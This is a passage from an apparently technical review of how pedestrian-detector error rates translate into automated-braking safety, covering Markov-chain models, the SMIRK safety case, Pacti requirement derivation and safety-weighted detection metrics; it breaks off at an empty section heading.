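| nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Each column adds up to 1, and the top left entry is the recall for pedestrians, 67%.

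The road is a row of 65 cells, with a piece of pavement beside cell 57. The car's state is its cell and its speed in cells per step, and its speed can change by at most one unit per step. The controller treats every detector output as true. If the detector reports a pedestrian, the controller follows a plan to stop the car at cell 56. If it reports another object, the controller slows the car to speed 1, and if it reports an empty pavement, the controller accelerates the car to its maximum speed.

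For each state, the researchers work out what the controller would do after each of the three possible detector outputs. They then add each output's probability, taken from the matrix, to the link from the present state to the state that output leads to. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of moving from one to another is fixed and depends only on the present state. The researchers build a separate chain for each true situation.

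The researchers write the requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. The car must stop at cell 56 if a pedestrian is there, must not stop there otherwise, and must not stop at any earlier cell. A standard program then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that meet these requirements.

A version small enough to solve by hand has two speeds and a stop line three cells ahead. At each step the detector outputs "pedestrian" or "nobody", then the car changes speed by at most one unit and moves. The car slows to speed 1 after "pedestrian", stopping once it is at the line, and speeds up to 2 after "nobody". The last column gives the probability of stopping at the line, where r is the probability that the detector outputs "pedestrian".

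| Cells to the line, speed | After "pedestrian" | After "nobody" | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, speed 1 | stops at the line | drives past | r |
| 0, speed 2 | drives past | drives past | 0 |
| 1, speed 1 | 0, speed 1 | drives past | r² |
| 1, speed 2 | 0, speed 1 | drives past | r² |
| 2, speed 1 | 1, speed 1 | 0, speed 2 | r³ |
| 3, speed 2 (start) | 2, speed 1 | 1, speed 2 | r × r³ + (1 − r) × r² |

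With a recall of 80%, the car stops for 54% of pedestrians; with 90%, for 74%; and with 99%, for 97%. The same formula gives the chance of a needless stop if r is replaced by f, the chance that the detector reports a pedestrian when nobody is there. An f of 5% leads to a needless stop at 0.2% of empty crossings, because the car stops only after several false detections at the right moments.

Oddly, the car in the small model is less likely to stop if the detector finds the pedestrian on its first look. The chance of stopping is r³ after a first-look detection and r² after a first-look miss, or 51% and 64% at a recall of 80%. Early detection slows the car, which gives the detector more looks and so more chances to miss, and this car speeds up again after any single miss. A tracker in a real system would keep following the pedestrian after a miss.

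The 2021 results show how much can depend on the vehicle while the detector stays the same. With a maximum speed of 1, the car's last look decides everything, so it stops for a pedestrian with a probability of 10/15, or 67%. A car that starts at speed 10 needs to slow down at every step. It must get "pedestrian" or "other object" nine times in a row, since both make it brake, and then "pedestrian" at the end:

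(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.089

The paper prints this as 0.895, but the formula gives about 0.09. Both cars use the same confusion matrix, so they have the same precision and recall.

### Why the highest recall is not always best

A detector that always outputs "pedestrian" has 100% recall and would make the car in the small model stop at every crossing. Developers choose among less extreme versions of this behavior whenever they set the confidence threshold.

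Suppose the car reaches 1,000 crossings and someone is waiting at 50 of them. A strict threshold gives a recall of 80% and an f of 5%, and a loose one gives a recall of 95% and an f of 30%.

| Threshold | Pedestrians the car fails to stop for | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| strict | 23 | 2 |
| loose | 7 | 68 |

The loose threshold prevents 16 failures and adds 66 needless stops. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the detection score doesn't measure.

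Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied precision and recall for a car with a maximum speed of 5. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian and less likely to keep going when there was none. They concluded that maximising either measure alone cannot satisfy all the requirements.

Higher recall did help pedestrians in these results, and it did worse overall only because one of the requirements forbids needless stops. That requirement is reasonable, since sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash and drivers switch off systems that brake needlessly. But the model counts both passing a pedestrian without stopping and stopping at an empty pavement simply as failures, and most people would weigh them very differently.

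### Error rates that change with distance

A single confusion matrix applies the same error rates to the detector at 5 m and at 40 m. It also counts every missed person, although a car that detects one member of a group at a crossing will stop for all of them. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) uses a separate matrix for each band of distance, and scores whether the detector found any pedestrian in the band rather than whether it found each one. With YOLOv3, a camera-based detector, on nuScenes data, these changes raised the computed probability of meeting the requirements.

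Badithela's later thesis chapter, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, applies the method to the laser-based PointPillars on 6,019 nuScenes scans. Its counts of individual pedestrians give these recalls:

| Distance | Labelled pedestrians | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 m | 2,907 | 64% |
| 11 to 20 m | 8,222 | 66% |
| 21 to 30 m | 6,887 | 62% |
| 31 to 40 m | 5,484 | 60% |

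Distance makes surprisingly little difference for this detector. The counts include no pedestrians beyond 40 m, probably because nuScenes does not score objects beyond 40 to 50 m, depending on their class. For a car at 15 m/s, the data therefore cover only about the last ten of the 24 useful frames.

How people are grouped matters more. The detector found 63% of pedestrians when they were counted individually, and it reported at least one pedestrian in 75% of the distance bands that contained any. But the laser scanner covers all directions, so a band can include a person behind the car, and finding that person does not help someone at the crossing ahead. The chapter therefore also divides each band into patches 2.5 m wide, about the width of a car, which brings the figure back to 63%. With patches, the computed probability of stopping for a pedestrian falls between the results of the other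 two methods.

None of the versions comes close to the failure probability usually expected of such systems, which the chapter puts at between one in a million and one in a billion. In its model, the probability of stopping approaches 1 only when the detector finds more than 99% of pedestrians. The chapter attributes the low results to the use of a single type of sensor and the lack of a tracker. The model also works in reverse, to derive the recall a detector needs at each distance. The group's next paper, *Task-Relevant Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, is due to become publicly available on 15 October 2026.

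### Where the assumptions fail

Multiplying probabilities from one step to the next assumes that the errors are independent, and the result can be wrong in either direction if they are not. In the small model with a recall of 80%, the car fails to stop for 46% of pedestrians if the misses are random, but for only 20% if the detector always misses the same people, because it then detects everyone else in every frame. If the car brakes after a single detection, random misses are harmless, but it still fails to stop for the 20% of pedestrians the detector always misses. Whether random misses are worse than persistent ones therefore depends on how much information the car keeps between frames.

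The small model underestimates needless stops because it assumes that errors are independent. When f is 5%, the vehicle stops needlessly at 0.2% of empty crossings if the false answers are random. But if one crossing in twenty has a poster that the detector always mistakes for a person, and all the false answers come from these posters, the vehicle stops needlessly at 5% of empty crossings.

The models also assume that the error rates are known. The nuScenes rates come from two cities and from repeated scans of the same people, so the 2,907 labelled pedestrians within 10 m provide far fewer than 2,907 separate tests. The thesis chapter mentions later work by other researchers that adds confidence intervals to the rates. These intervals describe uncertainty about the test data but do not account for streets where the detector performs differently.

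The calculation leaves out more than three quarters of the detector's false pedestrians. The thesis tables list 2,488 boxes that PointPillars labelled as pedestrians where the annotators had marked no object. The chapter ignores these on the grounds that unlabelled things are not relevant to evaluating the detector. It does count the 751 cases in which the detector mistook a labelled obstacle for a pedestrian. Any of the ignored detections that lay in the car's path could make it brake unnecessarily.

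Finally, the Markov models assume a static scene in which the pedestrian waits beside the road, the car knows where the crossing is, and the detector makes no position errors. If someone instead steps out from behind a parked van 20 m ahead, a car travelling at 15 m/s has no useful frames. Even if the detector finds them at once, the car hits them at about 25 km/h.

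## Safety arguments: deriving detector requirements from the braking task

The models above calculate whether the car stops from the detector's error rates. A company that wants to put a braking system on the road has to work backwards, first deciding how often the car may fail and then working out what the detector must achieve, at what distance and over how many frames. The result is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

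### What the standards require

Carmakers have long followed ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a failed chip. But a neural network can fail to detect a pedestrian without malfunctioning in this way. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. It requires developers to list the hazards, look for the conditions that trigger them, and change the design wherever the risk is unacceptable. They then test the system in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is small enough.

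ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI components. It requires developers to derive a component's safety requirements from the vehicle's and to specify the data they train and test it on.

Neither document sets a permissible miss rate or prescribes a detection metric. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that such standards leave each company to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Companies rarely publish how they do this, so Borg's team built a braking system and published its whole safety case.

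### SMIRK: from two hazards to six limits

SMIRK is a pedestrian AEB system that runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small neural network trained to find pedestrians. If the network finds one, a "safety cage" checks that the detection resembles the training data and is physically plausible. If it passes both checks, the car brakes at full force.

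The system is meant for very easy conditions: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

In a workshop, the project partners identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, which has very severe consequences, although the driver can still brake. The second is that it brakes for no reason ("ghost braking"), which can also be fatal and which the driver cannot counteract. The vehicle-level requirement is therefore that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

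To turn this into limits for the detector, Borg's team used AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine-learning components. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) describes the method. AMLAS prescribes 34 documents, from the description of the operating conditions to a log of known errors, but it does not supply the limits.

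| Quantity | Limit | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | an example in the AMLAS guide, checked in trials |
| misses within 50 m | at most 7% | inspired by an earlier study of neural-network monitors |
| false positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1%, or 0.001 | the same study |
| runs of misses within 80 m | at most one miss per pedestrian in 99% of five-frame sequences | adapted from an example about crossings |
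| position error within 80 m | at most 50 cm | adapted from the same example |
| processing speed | at least 10 images a second | faster reactions would barely shorten the braking distance |

The crossing example comes from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). SMIRK reuses most of its requirements, including a rule that labelled boxes may be at most 10% larger than the person. Borg's team made some of them more exact, for example by replacing a "sufficient" range of training images with one that covers distances from 10 to 100 m and pedestrians moving at up to 15 km/h. The team also added the limits on misses and false positives.

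However, a car approaching a crossing has a known place to monitor, while SMIRK must react to a person anywhere on a road with a 70 km/h limit. A number that suits one of these tasks therefore needs separate justification for the other.

### The missing step from braking to a miss rate

*The Missing Link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a general gap, because often no argument connects the requirements in a vehicle's safety case to the detection performance stated in a detector's. The paper proposes a template for that argument, in which the detector's requirements must follow deductively from the vehicle's.

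SMIRK has part of such an argument. Borg's team checked the four-second trigger against braking distances at different speeds. At 70 km/h, a car travels 78 m in four seconds, which fits the 80 m range in the requirements. With the half-second delay and hard braking assumed in the previous section, the car needs 37 m to stop. The detector therefore has 41 m, or about 21 frames, to find the pedestrian in time.

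The 7% limit on misses does not follow from these figures. Because SMIRK can brake after a single detection, the limit is much stricter than necessary if misses are random. It is much too loose if the detector always misses the same 7% of people.

The limit on runs of misses is closer to the braking task because it concerns misses that follow one another. It is also stricter. If misses were random, a detector with a 7% miss rate would have two or more misses in 4% of five-frame sequences. To stay within the permitted 1%, its miss rate could be no higher than about 3.3%.

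### What the tests found

Engineers who had not worked on the detector tested it on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had set aside. The table gives the results for the detector alone and for the detector with the part of the safety cage that rejects unfamiliar images.

| Quantity | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
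| misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| false positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and in the full system tests no image took longer than 52 milliseconds to process. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

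SMIRK passed the test for runs of misses only because the test used a looser limit than the requirement. The requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the test allowed them in 3%, and SMIRK with its safety cage had them in 2.3%. Without the cage, SMIRK would have met the 1% limit easily but failed on false positives.

The cage removed 307 false positives within 80 m, along with 2,762 correct detections. All of the lost detections were within 50 m of the car, and 2,546 were of one simulated person, a male construction worker. The cage often rejected him because it rejects whatever looks unlike its training images, which showed only a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual clothes.

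These misses also came in clusters. With the cage, SMIRK missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 m. If the misses had been random, about 0.4% of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more, but the actual figure was six times as high. The running system also has a rule that makes clusters worse. Once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show, so if the object is a person, the car never brakes for them.

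Within 80 m, average precision fell only slightly, from 0.9945 to 0.988, while the number of misses rose from 210 to 2,972. Borg's team had selected the network by its average precision at an IoU of 0.5 because a simple metric makes a safety case easier to follow. They considered the log-average miss rate needlessly complex for a road with one pedestrian.

### Perfect detection, two collisions

The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. These came from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance, and covered every pair of settings at least once. In every run, SMIRK recognised the pedestrian in the first image after the radar's warning and started to brake, but the vehicle still hit the pedestrian in two runs.

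In one of these runs, the pedestrian started 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, and the car had slowed to 3 m/s when it hit them. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit them at 15.99 m/s (58 km/h). With a half-second delay and hard braking, the car should have slowed to about 12 m/s, so the brakes must have taken hold much later than that. The recorded detection delay was zero, but the team measured it from the radar's first warning, so it would not reveal whether that warning came late.

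Both runs counted as passes because the test required only that SMIRK start braking. That is a reasonable test of the detector, which could not have done better, but it means a system can meet every requirement in the safety case and still hit someone at almost full speed.

### Working backwards with Pacti

SMIRK's team took most of its limits from earlier work. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) show in *Pacti* how to calculate a limit instead. Pacti is a software tool that works with contracts, each of which states what a component guarantees as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Given the contracts for a whole system and its existing parts, Pacti derives a contract for the missing part, an operation called the quotient.

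In their example, the missing part is the detector of a car approaching a crossing. The researchers first chose how likely the car must be to behave correctly when a pedestrian is there. For a distance d between 1 and 10, the probability must be at least

0.99 × (1 − 0.1d)

They then used Markov chains, as in the previous section, to find out how the car's controller performs with detectors of different quality. For a detector that recognises pedestrians with a probability r of at least 0.6, the controller guarantees correct behaviour with a probability of at least

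1.58r − 0.622

The detector is good enough if the guarantee is at least as high as the requirement:

1.58r − 0.622 ≥ 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d)

r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

| Distance | Required probability of correct behaviour | Required recall for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% |
| 3 | 69% | 83% |
| 5 | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 60% |

The last row requires 60% although the formula gives only 39%, because the controller's guarantee doesn't apply to detectors below 60%. Pacti calculates similar bounds for the other diagonal entries of the confusion matrix. For an empty crossing, the detector has to be right only 60% of the time, so it could falsely report something on four looks out of ten.

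These requirements are illustrative and far too loose for a real car, but the method limits how much they can be tightened. Even with a perfect detector (r = 1), the formula guarantees correct behaviour with a probability of only 95.8%. No detector could therefore satisfy a requirement of 99% at every distance, let alone the failure rates of one in a million or less that Badithela's thesis chapter mentions. The cause is probably the straight line used to approximate the controller's real performance, which has to underestimate that performance at some points to avoid overestimating it at others.

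Because the 96% is calculated, a reader who disagrees with it can see whether to dispute the required safety, the controller or the Markov chain. SMIRK's 7% has no calculation to check. Pacti's result still depends on the Markov model's assumptions, including that errors are independent, which SMIRK's clustered misses violate.

### What counts as a true positive

A limit on misses or false positives is ambiguous until someone defines how to count them. For example, SMIRK's figure of 94.4% for pedestrians identified is the number of correct detections divided by all images within 80 m, including about 5,900 that contain no pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would score only 96.3% by this measure. Dividing the same detections by only the images that contain a pedestrian gives a recall of 98.0%.

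Many of SMIRK's false positives were also real people. In one image, the detector put a box around a pedestrian, but a stray pixel below the arm had stretched the labelled box, so the IoU was only 0.3. With the safety cage, most remaining false positives were distant children whose boxes did not fit well enough. Braking for them would have been correct. Borg and colleagues therefore use "ghost braking" for the vehicle's error and "false positive" for the detector's. They found that even within the project, newcomers struggled to see how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive.

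Hoss's checklist sets out the choices that testers must make and publish before others can interpret their counts. The next table applies two sets of rules to an invented scene with five labelled pedestrians. Most of the situations resemble examples from the checklist, and a tester could defend either rule in each row.

| Situation | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| one box on a person in plain view | match | match |
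| two boxes on the same person | match and false positive | match |
| a person behind a truck, labelled from a drone | miss | not counted |
| a person just inside the tested area, with the box just outside | miss | match |
| a pedestrian reported as a cyclist | miss and false positive | match with wrong class |

Under the strict rules, the detector has two matches, three misses and two false positives, which gives a recall of 40% and a precision of 50%. Under the lenient rules, the same output gives 100% for both.

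Which rule is better depends on the rest of the car. Reporting a pedestrian as a cyclist may do no harm if the planner brakes for both, but it matters if the planner predicts that the "cyclist" will ride on at 20 km/h. Missing the person behind the truck is acceptable if the planner always treats that space as possibly occupied. Hoss thinks it is probably impossible to write all the conditions for safe driving into the counting rules, because public roads are too varied.

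### A false-alarm budget

A developer can set a tolerable rate of false activations and divide it among the stages of the system. Suppose a company accepts one false activation in 10,000 hours of driving. If a million cars each drive an hour a day, the fleet will still have 100 false activations a day.

At 10 frames a second, a detector with 0.1 FPPI produces 3,600 false detections an hour, or 36 million in 10,000 hours. The later stages must remove all but one of them.

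A tracker can meet this requirement fairly easily, provided the errors are random. Suppose it accepts an object only after four consecutive detections in the same place, and a false box is equally likely to appear in any of 100 places. After one false detection, the chance of another in the same place in the next frame is 0.1/100, or one in a thousand, so the chance of three more in a row is one in a billion. On average, 0.04 of the 36 million false detections would get through, which is well within the budget.

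Persistent false detections, such as a poster mistaken for a person, still get past the tracker. The budget allows one poster, statue or oddly shaped bush to trigger the brakes every 10,000 hours, or 500,000 km at an average of 50 km/h. Whether a car can meet this budget depends on how often such objects appear to be in its path and how well the other sensors and the planner rule them out. FPPI provides almost no information about either.

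SMIRK's limit of 0.001 FPPI is a hundred times stricter than the 0.1 in this example, but it would still permit 360,000 false detections in 10,000 hours if the detector ran all the time. The radar greatly reduces that number because it triggers the detector only when something is in the way. Converting either the limit or the test results into false activations per hour would require knowing how often that happens.

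Showing with 95% confidence that a car keeps to the budget of one false activation in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of driving without one. If a test fleet drives only 10,000 hours without one, the true rate could still be three times too high. In 26 SMIRK simulations with objects such as cones and cubes in the car's path, the car never braked for any of them. Even if these had been a random sample of such encounters, the result would be compatible with ghost braking in one of every nine.

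### Test sets that do not match the road

All the arguments above depend on error rates measured on a test set. The pedestrians in SMIRK's 208,884 test images are copies of just three simulated people: a businesswoman, a child and the construction worker. Without the construction worker, the safety cage would have appeared to remove only 216 correct detections instead of 2,762. A fourth person in unfamiliar clothes could have changed the result again.

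The confidence threshold did not carry over to new images either. The developers set it at 0.448, which gave 0.1% false positives per image on their own validation images. On the next two sets of images, the rate was 0.42% and 0.21%. Cylinders were the only objects besides pedestrians in the development images, and the detector mistook many of the cones, spheres and pyramids in the later sets for people. Borg's team regard this as a particular weakness of simulated data, where the road contains only what someone has put there. Real recordings contain a much greater variety of objects, but nobody can list all the objects missing from them.

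A detector can also meet an overall limit while doing badly in a particular situation. People entering or leaving the camera's view appear in 1,031 of the test images, less than 0.5% of the total. With the safety cage, SMIRK missed 22% of them, about three times the 7% limit it met overall. The team logged this as a known error and attributed it to the general difficulty of detecting partly hidden people. On SMIRK's empty country road, only the edge of the picture hides people, but on city streets parked cars often hide them too.

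## Recorded scenes re-scored by danger and by delay

A benchmark gives the same weight to missing a pedestrian 5 m in front of the car as to missing one on the far pavement 60 m away. Safety-weighted metrics try to correct this by counting each error according to the danger it poses, using the same recordings and detector outputs as ordinary scores. Researchers have chosen quite different rules for deciding which errors are dangerous.

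### Counting only the people a car could hit

One option is to leave out everyone who is not in danger. Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, sort labelled objects by whether they could collide with the car in the time it needs to stop. An object poses an imminent risk if the two would collide at their present speeds and headings. It poses a potential risk if they could collide when both accelerate, brake or swerve as hard as possible, which means that at some moment t

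distance between their expected positions − a × t² < distance at which they touch

where a is 7.5 m/s². The paper then computes recall separately for each level of risk.

Bansal and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, which makes the rule very cautious. For a car at 15 m/s, the rule covers 2.2 seconds and treats anyone standing up to about 70 m straight ahead as a potential risk, although the car needs only about 24 m to stop. The formula allows the car to speed up and a pedestrian to accelerate as hard as a car, reaching about 60 km/h in that time.

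Bansal and colleagues also replace IoU with a requirement that the predicted box cover at least 80% of the true box, and they ignore the object's class. One large box around two people then counts as detecting both, which is enough for braking. But a box that filled the whole image would count as detecting everyone, so they advise against using their metric without precision.

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, use a safe distance instead. They take it from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a 2017 proposal that turns driving rules into minimum gaps between road users. Their software predicts everyone's position for slightly longer than the car needs to brake to a stop, and looks for undetected objects that come closer than the RSS distance. For a detector without a tracker, the score is roughly

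score = injury factor × delay factor × (accuracy + mean IoU of matches) / 2

accuracy = 1 − (misses + false positives) / labelled objects

The injury factor depends on the worst collision that a missed object could cause. It is 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for probable death. The delay factor falls as the detector takes longer to find objects inside the safe distance.

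In one street scene from the KITTI dataset, the detector found five of nine road users and made no false detections, so its recall was 56% and its precision 100%. Its safety score was 0 because one of the four road users it missed was a cyclist inside the safe distance. Volk and colleagues had increased the speeds in the recording until the calculation predicted a collision, and the real cyclist was not about to be hit.

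Feifel and colleagues select people by braking distance:

distance = 2 m + 4 m + v² / (2μg) + v × t

The first two terms are a margin and the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car, μ is the road's friction coefficient, g is gravitational acceleration and t is the processing time. At 30 km/h on a slippery road (μ = 0.3), with 0.4 seconds of processing, the distance is 22 m. Clearly visible people within that distance form the "foreground", and the study computes a separate log-average miss rate (LAMR) for them.

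The same formula gives a distance of 45 m at 50 km/h, so a person 30 m away counts as background only because the study assumes a slow car. The foreground also excludes anyone largely hidden, even someone stepping out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead.

Two of these papers are older than their online dates. Volk and colleagues presented their safety score at a 2020 conference but did not post the preprint until December 2025. The image detectors they compare are all from before 2019. Feifel and colleagues first presented their study at a workshop in Vienna in July 2022, more than three years before the 2025 version.

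### Weighting by distance and time

A cut-off at 22 m counts a person 21 m away in full and a person 23 m away not at all. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight between 0 and 1 instead. They calculate its present distance, how close it will pass if nobody changes speed or direction, and how long it will take to get there. Each of these three quantities, x, gives a partial weight

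k = 1 − (x / limit)²

or 0 if x is beyond the limit. The partial weights combine to

weight = 1 − (1 − k₁) × (1 − k₂) × (1 − k₃)

The paper tests the metric only on cars. The table applies it to people standing near a car travelling at 15 m/s, with limits of 20 m, 20 m and 8 seconds, one of the paper's settings.

| Where the person stands | Weight |
|---|---|
| in the car's path, 40 m ahead | 1.00 |
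| 30 m ahead and 10 m to the side | 0.98 |
| 10 m behind the car | 0.75 |
| 25 m behind the car | 0 |

The person in the car's path rightly gets the highest weight, but someone 10 m to the side gets almost the same. One high partial weight makes the whole weight high, so the formula mostly separates objects ahead of the car from distant objects behind it. With these limits, it barely distinguishes a pedestrian in the road from one on the pavement.

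The weights go into modified versions of recall and precision. For recall, Ceccarelli and Montecchi divide the total weight of the objects the detector found by the total weight of all labelled objects. The weights in the numerator come from the detector's own estimates of position and speed, so overestimating the danger from one object can hide a failure to detect another. If two people each have a true weight of 0.5, and the detector finds only one but its estimates give that person a weight of 1, its weighted recall is 100%. The weighted precision would fall to 50%, so a tester who looks at both scores would notice.

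Weighting precision also helps because a false pedestrian in the car's path then lowers the score more than one far behind the car, which brings the score closer to a count of false activations. Bansal and colleagues leave out false positives.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi also mention a much simpler measure from earlier work, the distance up to which a detector finds every pedestrian. A developer can compare that number directly with the car's stopping distance. But a single missed person close to the car determines the result for the entire test set.

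*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the danger of a collision by its probable severity, calculated from accident statistics. It also gives the worst error 16 times the normal weight and the second worst four times, so that many correct detections of harmless objects cannot make up for one dangerous miss.

### Boxes on the wrong side of an object

A detected pedestrian can still be in danger if the predicted box is too far from the car, because the car may brake too late. A box that is too close makes the car brake early. IoU and the distance between box centres treat the two errors alike.

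Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, mention an earlier metric, support distance error, which compares how far the true and predicted objects are from the car lengthwise and sideways. They use two metrics of their own. The first, Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC), checks whether the predicted box covers the object as seen from the car and whether it is no farther away:

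USC = share of the object covered, as seen from the car × distance ratio

The distance ratio is the true distance divided by the predicted distance, capped at 1 and averaged over the nearest point and the two outermost visible corners. (The paper prints "max" where its description of the cap requires "min".) NDS-USC is the average of this score and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS).

The second metric, ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU), gives more weight to the parts of the true box that are closer to the car:

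EC-IoU = weighted overlap / (weighted area of true box + area of predicted box outside it)

weight of a point = (distance to the centre of the true box / distance to the point)^α

A higher α makes the near side count more. With α = 0 the formula is ordinary IoU.

The table applies these formulas to a car 4 m long and a pedestrian 60 cm deep, each centred 10 m straight ahead. The predicted box is the right size but is placed too near or too far by a quarter of its length. The USC values assume a sensor at half the object's height.

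| Predicted box | IoU | EC-IoU, α = 2 | EC-IoU, α = 4 | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car, 1 m too near | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| car, 1 m too far | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| pedestrian, 15 cm too near | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| pedestrian, 15 cm too far | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.96 |

EC-IoU clearly separates the two errors for the car. With α set to 4 and a match threshold of 0.5, only the nearer box would count. It barely separates them for the pedestrian, because the front of a person 10 m away is only about 6% closer than the back. When a person is in the road, it also penalises placing them on the pavement about as much as placing them farther into the road.

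USC gives full marks to any matched box that covers the object and is not too far away. A detector could therefore raise its USC by making every box larger and moving it closer, at the risk of needless braking. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that USC does not distinguish between boxes that satisfy its conditions, which is why they added EC-IoU.

### How much the rankings change

In the study by Feifel and colleagues, re-scoring the four network designs changed the order in the middle of the ranking but not which one came first. The table gives each design's average LAMR over 11 training runs. The last column counts only ghost detections as false positives, ignoring badly fitting boxes around real people.

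| Design | "Reasonable" subset | Foreground | Foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| MDLA-UP | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

FPN-ResNet rises from last place to second, swapping places with MDLA-UP. But the foreground contains only 348 people, and many of the differences there are no larger than the variation between training runs.

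The networks also did far better on these people than one would expect from the averages. At the lowest threshold tested, 37 of the 44 networks found every foreground pedestrian, and the other seven missed one each. But at its lowest foreground miss rate, even the network with the fewest ghost detections produced 0.48 per image, or almost five a second at ten images a second.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors under 1,500 combinations of limits. The ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations with a matching distance of 0.5 m, and in 1,425 with 4 m. Many of the detectors were nearly tied to begin with, so a changed ranking can reflect a very small difference in score. In one example at 2 m, the detector with the best average precision dropped to fourth, but only 0.0002 separated second from fourth.

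The changes were larger in the 2020 comparison by Volk and colleagues. On a simulated motorway, the detector RRC found only 4% of labelled objects, against 23% for YOLOv3, but got a higher safety score (0.19 against 0.14) because it found more of the objects that mattered. Both scores fall into the lowest category, which Volk and colleagues describe as a high risk of fatality, so knowing which of the two detectors is safer is of little use to a developer.

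Liao and colleagues re-scored camera and laser detectors on nuScenes using USC. Camera detectors scored much closer to laser detectors, since USC tolerates boxes that are too large or too near. The camera detector PGD and the combined camera and laser detector BEVFusion looked weaker than they did on standard scores, and PETR, another camera detector, even more so. After both camera detectors had further training with EC-IoU, PETR led PGD on NDS by 52.4% to 48.9%, but PGD led on NDS-USC by 65.3% to 64.7%.

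The paper's most useful result concerns cars that also receive data from sensors at an intersection. For systems using only laser scanners, adding the roadside data raised mean average precision (mAP) from 57.0% to 67.5% when detections were matched by ordinary IoU, but only from 55.1% to 55.8% when they were matched by EC-IoU. The combined system tended to place objects slightly too far from the car, a fault that developers can correct but that did not show up in the ordinary IoU scores.

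Gamerdinger and colleagues built an extreme case to show what F1 can hide. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one simulated scene, a car approaches an intersection and its detector misses a vehicle coming from the left. The researchers created the miss with a statistical model of a laser scanner. The F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other objects, but the safety score falls from 0.74 in the first frame to 0.04 in the 28th as the two vehicles get closer. The researchers say that in most scenarios the safety score gives results similar to those of ordinary scores.

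Bansal and colleagues found similar agreement on 24 sequences of Waymo's public driving data. Recall for potentially risky objects rose and fell with ordinary recall as the confidence threshold changed, because distant objects are harder to detect and less dangerous. The main difference was that reducing the image size lowered ordinary recall more than recall for the risky objects, so a smaller and faster network may lose less safety than one would expect from its benchmark score.

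### Children and people in the dark

Weighting by position does not show whether a detector misses children more often than adults, or misses people more often at night than by day, and small test sets make such differences hard to detect. If 7% of the 348 foreground pedestrians in Feifel's study were children, the same share as in the INRIA test set, there would be about 24 of them. One missed child would then change the miss rate for children by four percentage points. By the usual statistical formula, a test needs roughly 500 different children and 500 different adults to have an 80% chance of showing that a detector misses 9% of one group and 4.5% of the other. The study also cannot be used to compare night with day, because the street images in CityPersons were taken in daytime.

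The choice of weights can make a difference between groups less visible. *EPSM* estimates the probability that a collision kills a pedestrian as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(8.0941 − 0.0012V² − 0.0525A))

where V is the car's speed, evidently in km/h, and A is the pedestrian's age. At 50 km/h, the probability is about 1% for an eight-year-old and 29% for an 80-year-old. A similar formula covers serious injuries. After converting both to a severity between 0 and 1, the metric gives the child 0.50 and the older person 0.74.

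Those weights may describe injuries correctly, but a detector that misses children would get a better safety score than one that misses older people equally often. Reporting miss rates separately for each group would avoid this problem.

### Detections that come too late

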